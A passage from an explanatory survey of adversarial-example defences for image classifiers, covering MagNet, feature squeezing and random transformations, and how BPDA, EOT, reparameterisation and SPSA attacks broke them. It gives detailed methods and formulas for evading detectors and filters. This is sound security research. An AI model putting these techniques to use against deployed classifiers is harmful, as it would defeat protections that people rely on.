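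On CIFAR-10 the combined system scored above 80% at every confidence level κ from 0 to 100. On MNIST it stayed above 99% from 0 to 40, with no visible dip. But these attackers found the gap only by chance, as κ varied. An attacker who knew about the detectors could search for changes that fooled the classifier while staying just under each detector's threshold.

### Eight autoencoders and a random choice

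Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet would withstand a white-box attacker, and they called white-box defence impractical in their slides *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer and classifier together, every resulting example fooled the system.

MagNet was designed to resist a grey-box attacker, who does not know the trained parameters. The idea came from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as the key stays secret. The defender would train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or even each image. An attacker who could not predict the choice would need an example that fooled all of them.

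This works only if the autoencoders differ enough that an example made for one fails on the others. Meng and Chen trained eight together, with a loss that penalises resemblance:

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE( x, aeᵢ(x) ) − α Σᵢ MSE( aeᵢ(x), a(x) ),

where MSE is the mean squared error and a(x) is the average of the eight outputs. The first sum is small when each autoencoder copies its input well. The second is large when the outputs differ from their average, and the minus sign rewards that difference. They trained the networks separately for three epochs (passes through the training data), then together for ten more with α = 0.2.

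Meng and Chen generated adversarial examples against each of eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on all eight. Accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1% when the defender used the autoencoder under attack, and between 90.5% and 94.1% otherwise. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%.

That last range, the source of MagNet's reported 80% grey-box accuracy, follows from the defender's random choice among eight autoencoders. Accuracy is zero when the defender picks the attacked autoencoder, which happens one time in eight, and about 92.6% otherwise, so the average is 81%. Using sixteen autoencoders would have raised the average to about 87% without making any of them harder to fool.

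The attacker in this test was also weaker than the grey-box setting allows. The Carlini-Wagner attack handles one network at a time, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and attacked a single autoencoder. They considered high-confidence examples unfair without detectors to catch them, so they set κ to 0. An example made at κ = 0 barely crosses the decision boundary, and a slight difference between two autoencoders can push it back. The test showed that such examples rarely carry over from one autoencoder to another. Meng and Chen assumed that fooling the whole collection at once was infeasible but did not try it.

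### Carlini and Wagner's grey-box attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did try it, without access to the defender's networks. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own to serve as stand-in detectors and reformers, separate from the 16 that they trained for the defender. Then they looked for one image that would fool all the stand-ins:

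minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 ).

This extends the usual Carlini-Wagner objective, where Rⱼ is a stand-in reformer, Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold. The term weighted by c falls as the classifier favours the attacker's chosen class t after each reformer has processed the image. The new term, weighted by d, is zero once every detector's score is below its threshold. Adding it solved the problem that had led Meng and Chen to leave the detectors out of their test.

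To give the examples a margin of safety, Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1, which pushed them a little past the boundary. They also made their stand-in detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%, so that an image accepted by the stand-ins would probably get past the originals. The search took 10,000 steps per image, with binary searches for c and d. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders or the other settings.

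| Dataset | System | Attack success | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No defence | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

An attack succeeded only if it produced a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label. MagNet forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still small. An L2 change of 2.25 on a digit is the same size as flipping about five pixels from black to white. A change of 0.45 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 0.008, or two steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

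Carlini and Wagner used Meng and Chen's released code for MNIST. The code did not cover CIFAR-10, so they rebuilt that version from the description in Meng and Chen's paper. Their CIFAR-10 result therefore depends on a close reconstruction of the published design.

The paper also broke APE-GAN, a similar scheme that uses a generative network as its reformer. Its closing advice is that researchers who claim grey-box security should train a copy of their own defence and attack that, because examples made on an undefended classifier understate what a grey-box attacker can do. Later evidence supports this. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, even the least effective defended source model lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage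 points more, on average, than undefended sources did. They calculate that tests using only undefended sources can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

Their results also suggest that a defender gains something by hiding whether a model is defended, because attacks worked best when the source and target models were both defended or both undefended. That advantage does not support MagNet's grey-box claim, which concerned an attacker who already knew the design.

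### Why the random choice did not act as a secret key

MagNet's autoencoders must all pass almost the same image to the same fixed classifier, so they cannot differ as the keys of a good cipher do, where decrypting with the wrong key produces gibberish. Clean accuracy with the eight autoencoders ranged only from 88.7% to 89.3%. An attacker who trains another autoencoder by the same recipe gets one that works about as well and can use it as a substitute for the defender's.

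*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) describes a defence whose keys are much less interchangeable. Its classifier learns from images transformed with a private key, and 100,000 randomly guessed keys gave an average accuracy of about 30% and a best of 57%. These results rule out the easy substitution that worked against MagNet, but an attacker may still find another way to imitate the transformation.

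The diversity loss does little to prevent this because it compares the autoencoders' outputs, while an attacker uses their gradients. Suppose one autoencoder returns the same image as another but slightly brighter, so that ae₂(x) = ae₁(x) + b for some constant b. The loss registers a difference between them, but any change to the input changes both outputs by the same amount, so a change that pushes one output towards the wrong class pushes the other in the same direction.

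Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, call this alignment gradient consensus. They measure it between two transformations by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, g₁ and g₂:

Γ = ( g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) )².

A value of 1 means the gradients lie along the same line, and 0 means they are at right angles. Guesmi and Shafique train a set of small filters to lower this alignment directly. In their own tests on ImageNet, they report large gains in robustness against established attacks, including AutoAttack and attacks that use BPDA and EOT.

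A change tuned to one autoencoder can exploit that network's quirks and fail on others, as Meng and Chen found. Carlini and Wagner's attack sums over 32 autoencoders, so the change has to work on all of them at once and must rely mostly on directions they share. The defender's 16 autoencoders share these directions too, so the attacker needs only a representative sample, however many autoencoders the defender trains.

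This weakens a proposal in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) to choose at random among denoisers with different private keys. The paper argues that nobody could train copies for every possible key, but Carlini and Wagner did not need every possible autoencoder to beat MagNet. Denoisers with different keys might have less in common than MagNet's autoencoders, but the paper does not test the idea.

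Combining different kinds of defence doesn't necessarily help either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently. Fooling all three took little more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone, and adaptive examples that fooled one defence often fooled another.

### An attack that did not need to know about MagNet

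After Carlini and Wagner's result, MagNet could still claim to stop oblivious attackers. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, disproved that too, with an existing attack called EAD (elastic-net attack to deep neural networks). EAD adds one term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c · loss(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β ‖x′ − x‖₁.

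Here β is the weight on the L1 norm of the change. After each step, EAD restores the original value of any pixel that has changed by β or less and shrinks every larger change by β. This makes the change sparser and concentrates it on the pixels that matter most to the classifier. With β = 0, EAD reduces to the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

Lu and colleagues built their adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and then tested them on MagNet. At its best settings, the EAD attack got 90.2% of its examples past MagNet on MNIST and 79.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. EAD was especially effective at confidence levels around 10 to 20, where neither the reformer nor the detectors work well.

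They trained their own copy of MagNet because they could not reproduce the published scores, even with the original settings. Their copy was weaker. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against it 52% of the time on CIFAR-10, whereas Meng and Chen had reported less than 20% at every confidence level. EAD might therefore have succeeded less often against the original networks. The difference between the two attacks is still informative because both were tested on the same copy.

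EAD's changes were also larger, with a mean L2 size of 2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST for the best settings of each attack. Raising κ makes the Carlini-Wagner changes larger too, but no value that Lu and colleagues tried raised that attack's success rate above 10%, so size alone doesn't explain EAD's success. They attribute it to EAD removing unnecessary changes to unimportant pixels. They also tested whether MagNet was vulnerable because its autoencoders were trained on squared errors, but autoencoders trained on absolute errors failed against EAD as well.

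Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet, using suggestions from Meng. They added two Jensen-Shannon detectors to the MNIST version, which had none, and increased the number of filters in the autoencoders from 3 to 256.

| Version of MagNet | Clean accuracy | EAD's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original design | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, two extra detectors | 97.75% | 55.6% |
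| MNIST, 256 filters | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, both changes | 97.55% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, original design | 83.33% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 256 filters | 83.40% | 93.7% |

The extra detectors helped, though more than half of EAD's examples still got through and clean accuracy fell by over a percentage point. The bigger autoencoders improved MagNet's results against the Carlini-Wagner attack on both datasets but made it more vulnerable to EAD. Testing only with Carlini-Wagner, the attack Meng and Chen had used, would have made the bigger autoencoders look like an improvement.

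Knowing the defence still gave an attacker a large advantage. Carlini and Wagner's grey-box examples succeeded more often than EAD's and made the classifier output a label the attacker had chosen. They also needed smaller changes on average (2.25 against 2.80 on MNIST, and 0.45 against 0.81 on CIFAR-10). The comparison is only approximate, because the two groups trained separate copies of MagNet.

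### MagNet as a benchmark

Researchers now use MagNet mainly as a baseline. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compared it with a new detector on CIFAR-10. Across 13 attacks, MagNet's accuracy in telling clean images from attacked ones ranged from 44.4% to 81.0%. It scored below 50% on seven of the attacks, which is no better than guessing if the two kinds of image are equally common.

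Breaking MagNet no longer takes an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. Five of the six agent set-ups reduced the accuracy of a third-party MagNet implementation from 71.1% to between 0.1% and 0.4%. The low starting accuracy suggests this version was less well tuned than the original, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating any single result as a definitive break. Still, MagNet was among the easier targets, since the most successful agent broke only 11 of the 51 implementations taken from real research code.

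## How can an attacker get past a transformation that has no useful gradient?

An attacker can compute gradients through a denoiser or one of MagNet's autoencoders, but other transformations have no useful gradient. If a defence rounds every pixel value, for example, the gradient is zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the image.

Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many defences with this property still had adversarial examples, which standard attacks had merely failed to find. They used the term obfuscated gradients for gradients that a defence's design has made missing, random or unusable, and described three kinds:

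- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defence is not differentiable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously on their way back through a long computation, such as a search that takes hundreds of steps to clean one image.

One defence can have several of these problems at once. Each has its own remedy, and attackers can combine them.

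### A stand-in for a missing gradient

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the transformation g and the classifier f to get the loss. The backward pass then works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying the rates of change at each step. For the combined system f(g(x)), the chain rule gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x),

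where J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each output of g changes with each input pixel. Rounding makes every entry of J(x) zero, so the whole product is zero however sensitive the classifier may be.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces only J(x). Since g(x) ≈ x for most cleaning transformations, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its J(x) is the identity matrix, which leaves

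∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

The attacker runs the real transformation, finds the direction that raises the classifier's loss at the transformed image, and moves the original image in that direction.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, u₁ and u₂, and a transformation rounds each to the nearest 0.1. The classifier computes the score 2u₁ − u₂ − 0.6 from the rounded values and answers class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The image (0.52, 0.31) rounds to (0.5, 0.3) and scores 0.1, so the answer is A. Moving either pixel by 0.01 does not change the rounded values or the score. The true gradient is zero here and everywhere else except at the values where the rounding jumps, where no gradient exists.

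The identity stand-in gives the gradient of the score itself, (2, −1), so the attacker lowers the score by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. A signed step of 0.08 leads to (0.44, 0.39), which rounds to (0.4, 0.4) and scores −0.2, so the answer changes to B. Eight steps of 0.01 would reach the same point. The first three would not change the rounded image, but the stand-in would still give the same direction.

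The identity cannot replace every transformation. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value has passed, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The output doesn't even have the same shape as the input. In such cases the attacker looks for some other differentiable function ĝ that behaves like g, and uses its matrix of rates of change:

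∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ Ĵ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding by replacing each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), where x is the pixel value and k/l is the threshold. The ramp rises steadily once x passes the threshold, so it has a usable gradient there.

### Why the forward pass keeps the real transformation

An attacker could use the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, which makes this an ordinary attack on a differentiable network. But if the stand-in is the identity, that network is just the undefended classifier, so the attack is oblivious to the defence.

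In the two-pixel example, the image (0.52, 0.31) scores 0.13 without rounding. An attacker seeking the smallest change that makes this score negative might move along the gradient to (0.46, 0.34), where the score is −0.02 and the attack seems to have worked. But the real system rounds that image back to (0.5, 0.3), gives it the original score of 0.1 and still outputs A.

When the attacker keeps the real transformation on the forward pass, every output comes from the defended system, and only the direction of each step is approximate. Errors in direction can partly average out, though BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing the transformation with a stand-in on both passes. That attack failed completely against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, and was many times less effective against thermometer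 encoding.

### When the stand-in is a poor one

BPDA can make a weak defence look strong if the stand-in's gradient points the wrong way. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies a random series of operations such as crops, blurs and colour changes. BaRT's designers had tested it with BPDA, using a small neural network to imitate each operation. Sitawarin and colleagues built a version with only differentiable operations so that they could compare BPDA with the exact gradient on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

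Attacks using the exact gradient reduced accuracy to 26.1%, while those using the learned stand-ins left it at 65.3%. Even the identity function lowered accuracy more than the learned stand-ins did. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in network depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, but a crop can move content much further across an image 224 pixels wide. The networks had also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that earlier operations had altered. The backward pass also multiplies the gradients of every operation in the series, so one poor stand-in can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

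Räber and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested image compressors. The next table shows their results for two compressors, HiFiC and Hyperprior, alongside those for BaRT. HiFiC is trained to produce realistic detail, and Hyperprior is its plainer counterpart.

| Defence and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Attack with true gradient | Attack with identity stand-in | Attack with learned stand-in |
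|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, 4/255 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC, 4/255 | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| BaRT, differentiable version, 16/255 | 87.4% | 26.1% | 41.3% | 65.3% |

The three methods rank in a different order for each defence. Against Hyperprior, whose true gradient is useless, even the identity works. Against HiFiC, the true gradient works best and the identity works worst, presumably because HiFiC generates new texture and its output is not close enough to its input. An attacker can't know the order in advance, so has to try several gradients. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) warn that BPDA often weakens attacks unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

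### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the method attackers use against random defences, came from research on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make objects that fooled a classifier from any viewpoint, so they treated changes of angle, lighting and camera noise as random transformations of the image. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

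A defence that transforms its input at random presents the attacker with the same problem. The attacker needs an image that fools the classifier on average over the random transformation t, and the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

Here E is the average over all possible draws of t, and t₁ to tₖ are the k fresh draws the attacker makes at each step of the attack.

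One draw isn't enough when the defence is random. Suppose the defence for the two-pixel classifier swaps the pixels half the time instead of rounding them. The image (0.65, 0.65) scores 0.05 with or without the swap. If the attacker's single draw has no swap, the gradient is (2, −1), and a signed step of 0.08 gives (0.57, 0.73). This scores −0.19 if the pixels stay in place but 0.29 if the defence swaps them, so the attack fails half the time and the average score is still 0.05. If the draw has a swap, the gradient is (−1, 2), and the attack works only when the defence swaps the pixels.

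The average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5), so the attacker darkens both pixels. The resulting image, (0.57, 0.57), scores −0.03 either way and always fools the classifier.

The attacker has to estimate this average from a limited number of draws. In the example, a single draw always gets one of the two directions wrong. Averaging ten draws gets both right about 66% of the time, and averaging 40 does so about 96% of the time. Using too few draws can therefore make a random defence look more robust than it is.

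The attack also has to use new random draws at each step. One defence, which resizes and pads each image at random, was originally tested with an attack on a fixed set of 21 patterns, and averaging over more was dismissed as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that this attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns, and that EOT with new draws at each step broke the defence.

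Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that designers were still mishandling randomness. The designers of ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, had restarted their attack many times without averaging the gradients within each run. Restarts can't replace averaging, because each new run still follows unreliable gradients. ME-Net's reconstruction isn't differentiable either, so the attack also used BPDA, treating the reconstruction as the identity function when computing gradients. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, BPDA alone left 35% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 BPDA gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

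BPDA combined with EOT is still a standard test. *TARO* (2026), which describes a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, runs this attack for 50 steps with 15 draws each, or 750 gradient computations per image. Hoang and colleagues tested PurSAMERE with its random seed fixed and known to the attacker. The defence then transforms a given image the same way every time, so the attacker doesn't need to average over draws.

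A defender may lose little by fixing the random choices. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that converting several randomised defences to deterministic ones did not reduce their robustness. Any protection came from other features of their design, and the randomness mainly made them harder to evaluate.

### Going around a long loop

Some defences clean an image by running an optimiser or a neural network many times. Each pass may be differentiable, but the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes together. Over 200 passes, a gradient that shrinks by 10% each time falls to less than a billionth of its original size, and one that grows by 10% each time becomes almost 200 million times larger.

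Reparameterisation avoids the loop altogether. Suppose g searches for the nearest image of a certain kind, such as one that a generative model can produce. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that g would leave alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

An attacker can avoid differentiating the transformation g by writing the image as h(z), where h produces only images that g leaves unchanged. The classifier's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), and the attacker can search over z using the gradients of f and h alone. For example, if the defence returns the nearest image whose two pixels are equal, the attacker can use h(z) = (z, z). The two-pixel classifier's score becomes z − 0.6, which has a slope of 1 however many steps the defence takes. Lowering z from 0.65 to 0.57 makes the score negative and changes the class.

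For a defence built on a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image, h is the generator itself. The attack on an original image x then has the same form as the Carlini-Wagner attack:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z)),

Each step differentiates through the generator only once.

The method depends on g leaving h(z) unchanged. Defense-GAN searches for the generator output nearest to the input, but the search is only approximate and can change an image that the generator itself produced. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that would have defeated the defence with a perfect search, but the actual search disrupted them, so they had to use BPDA instead.

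If a transformation runs in a loop, an attacker can use BPDA to replace the whole loop with the identity on the backward pass. The attacker can also compute gradients through a shorter loop. DiffPure, a defence that removes noise with a diffusion model, takes 100 small steps on CIFAR-10, too many for ordinary gradient computation to fit in memory. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), computed the attacker's gradients through a version with 20 larger steps. *ADBM* (2024) argues that this still does not give the full gradient.

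Gradient checkpointing lets an attacker compute the gradient through the whole defence with less memory. The software stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass, which takes more time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines checkpointing with EOT to attack an entire diffusion defence. Checkpointing cannot restore a gradient that has vanished.

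### Checking the result without gradients

All these methods can fail without it being obvious, because a poor stand-in, too few draws or a vanishing gradient leaves accuracy high, just as real robustness would. An attack that needs no gradients provides a check because it doesn't have these particular weaknesses.

Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It chooses a random direction v, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and measures the loss a short distance δ away on either side of the image:

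estimate = [ L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ] / (2δ) · v.

The attacker averages many such estimates and uses the result in place of the gradient. The measurements come from the complete defended system, so the system doesn't need to be differentiable.

The distance δ has to be large enough to change the transformation's output. In the rounding example, the attacker can change one pixel at a time and measure the score on either side of (0.52, 0.31). Changes of 0.01 don't cross a rounding boundary, so the estimated slope is zero, like the true gradient. With changes of 0.05, the first pixel rounds to 0.6 on one side and 0.5 on the other, so the score changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, which gives a slope of 2. The same measurement on the second pixel gives −1, so the attacker recovers the gradient (2, −1) without knowing how the defence rounds pixels.

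SPSA reduced accuracy to 0% on ImageNet photographs defended with JPEG compression, which includes a rounding step. Uesato and colleagues also ran it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where they had no reason to suspect a hidden weakness. The network kept 51% accuracy against SPSA and 47% against PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This is evidence that PGD missed few adversarial examples, though both methods might have missed the same ones.

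A gradient can also be correct at one point and useless a short distance away. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, makes the loss jump after tiny changes to the image. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the average slope around each image, estimated from 20,000 random perturbations, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

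Guesmi and Shafique compared the gradients of their defence, DRIFT, with slopes measured over distances between 0.0001 and 0.01, and found close agreement. They also confirmed that the gradients were not close to zero, as they would be with rounding. Both tests are local, so they don't establish that the gradients remain a good guide across the whole perturbation budget.

Uesato and colleagues report that SPSA, a gradient-free attack, is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient methods, so a slow defence may survive only because the attacker stopped too soon. Random defences also add noise to the attack's measurements, so the attacker must again average over random draws.

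### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). None of the nine had a mathematical proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke Defense-GAN, reducing its accuracy to 55%. All the attacks stayed within the limits that each paper had set for an attacker.

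Five of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients changed the input before classification. Another dropped neurons at random inside the network. The last was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers had not intended it as a defence. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce the robustness that the defences' designers had reported.

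Uesato and colleagues broke three of the same defences at about the same time with their own attacks, so the overall result is unlikely to depend on one group's code. But one of the six complete breaks was wrong as first published. Stochastic Activation Pruning, the defence that drops neurons, averages its output over many runs, and the re-implementation left this step out. When Dhillon and Carlini restored it, the original attack failed on most images even after 10,000 steps.

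They then tried BPDA, using the defended network on the forward pass and the original network, with no dropped neurons, on the backward pass. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.1% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The count of six breaks is therefore still correct, but one of them depends on an attack that was not in the 2018 study.

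## Do simple image filters and random transformations help?

An input transformation can be ordinary image processing, such as rounding the colours, blurring the image or compressing it. This takes very little computation and doesn't require training an extra neural network. In 2017 and 2018 researchers proposed many such filters, some of them random, and several scored well until attackers used BPDA and EOT against them.

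### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, observed that image files hold more detail than a classifier needs. A grey pixel has 256 possible values, yet people can read a digit in pure black and white. The extra detail gives an attacker more ways to alter the image, so Xu and colleagues removed some of it.

One of their filters, bit-depth reduction, rounds each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels:

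g(x) = round( (2ᵇ − 1) · x ) / (2ᵇ − 1).

One simple filter should erase small changes to many pixels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which should erase large changes to a few scattered pixels because an extreme value is rarely the median. Non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

Xu and colleagues tested the filters on CIFAR-10 with 11 oblivious attacks, using 100 images for each. The table gives accuracy under three of the attacks, the average over all 11, and accuracy on clean images.

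| Filter | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | All 11 attacks | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| 5-bit colour | 17% | 40% | 0% | 20.6% | 94.6% |
| 4-bit colour | 21% | 84% | 7% | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| Non-local means | 27% | 84% | 11% | 53.0% | 91.2% |
| 2 × 2 median | 38% | 87% | 88% | 77.3% | 89.3% |

Filters that undid more attacks also reduced clean accuracy more. FGSM, the crudest of the three attacks, withstood every filter better than the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack did. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because FGSM makes larger changes, and a short calculation supports them. With 4-bit colour, the levels are 0.067 apart. Suppose an attacker raises pixel values by 0.016, about the size of the FGSM changes in this test. If the values are evenly spread, 76% of them still round to the same level, but the other 24% move up a level.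 The average shift is therefore 0.24 × 0.067 = 0.016, the same as without the filter.

A coordinated change keeps its average effect on a weighted sum of pixels no matter how coarse the rounding is. But rounding adds random error, which can spoil a small, finely tuned change more easily than a large one. The L2 Carlini-Wagner changes were about a third the size of FGSM's.

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a filter alone. They built a detector that compares the classifier's probabilities p before and after squeezing:

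score(x) = max over filters g of ‖ p(x) − p(g(x)) ‖₁.

The score runs from 0, when the predictions match, to 2. The detector rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold, which was set so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used to choose it would be rejected. It caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, but only 20.8% of the FGSM examples on CIFAR-10. At the same false alarm rate as MagNet, it caught fewer attacks on MNIST (78.8% against 95.6%) and more on CIFAR-10 (61.9% against 50.5%).

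### Attacks that take the squeezing into account

He and colleagues attacked each filter separately and then the detector. They could compute gradients directly through median smoothing but not through rounding, so for rounding they ran the attack on the unfiltered classifier and checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled it. They restarted this search several times from random points. To beat the detector, they followed gradients from the original and smoothed versions of the image together and kept only results that scored below the detector's threshold.

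The attacks succeeded on every image, with these average L2 changes:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing gave no protection, and a larger 5 × 5 window on MNIST lowered the change required for a successful attack to 0.612. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average detector score of 0.168, while the original photographs averaged 0.225. A stricter threshold would therefore have rejected many ordinary images too.

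Beating the CIFAR-10 detector took a smaller change to the image than beating bit-depth reduction alone. This seems odd, because an image that gets past the detector should nearly always beat bit-depth reduction too. The most likely explanation is that the search against bit-depth reduction, which could not use gradients, missed smaller changes. If so, 0.945 overstates the protection that bit-depth reduction gives.

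Xu and colleagues replied by testing their own MNIST detector, which used a far stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 24% to 44% when it had to produce a particular one. In the successful attacks, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79, and some of the digits were no longer recognisable. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to the usual L∞ limit of 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

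They were right that an attack with no limit on the size of its changes is poor evidence of robustness under a fixed limit. But they clipped an attack designed to keep the L2 length small, and an attack designed for the L∞ limit might have done better. Their reply also covered only MNIST, while the changes that beat the CIFAR-10 detector were small. Sharma and Chen (2018) then evaded the detector on both datasets with little visible distortion, using stronger settings of existing attacks (*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*).

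### Why weak defences did not add up to a strong one

Feature squeezing combines filters that are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. He and colleagues also tested an ensemble, built by other researchers, of one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on some of the classes. The ensemble treats disagreement among its members as a sign of attack. He and colleagues minimised the combined loss of the general classifier and every specialist that could output the wrong label they had chosen. On MNIST, they got all of these classifiers to agree on the wrong label for every image, with an average change of 2.50, 81% larger than the change needed to fool an undefended classifier.

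To attack their combination of three independent detectors on CIFAR-10, they folded the classifier and detectors into a single network with one extra class, "adversarial", whose logit was

Z(adversarial) = (D(x) + 1) · max Zᵢ(x),

where D(x) is the highest of the three detectors' scores and is positive if any of them flags the image. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when a detector objects. An ordinary attack aimed at any other wrong class then evades all three detectors at once. The average change rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18, which was still imperceptible.

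He and colleagues explain this by transfer between detectors. Two of the three were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and the third measured how unusual an image looked in the classifier's last hidden layer. Examples made to evade one of the trained detectors also evaded the third 96% or 92% of the time, depending on the trained detector, so adding the third did little to stop them. Examples made to evade the third detector evaded the trained ones only 21% and 18% of the time. A combination makes an attack much harder only if evading one part makes it hard to evade another.

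Combining filters can still help against attackers who ignore them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, found that no single transformation reliably detected all the attacks they tried on ImageNet, but a network that combined the scores of nine transformations did much better. Their attacks targeted only the classifier, so the result does not contradict He and colleagues.

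### Compression, reconstruction and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, argued that a strong transformation should be both random and hard to differentiate. They predicted that median filtering would be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They tested five transformations on ImageNet:

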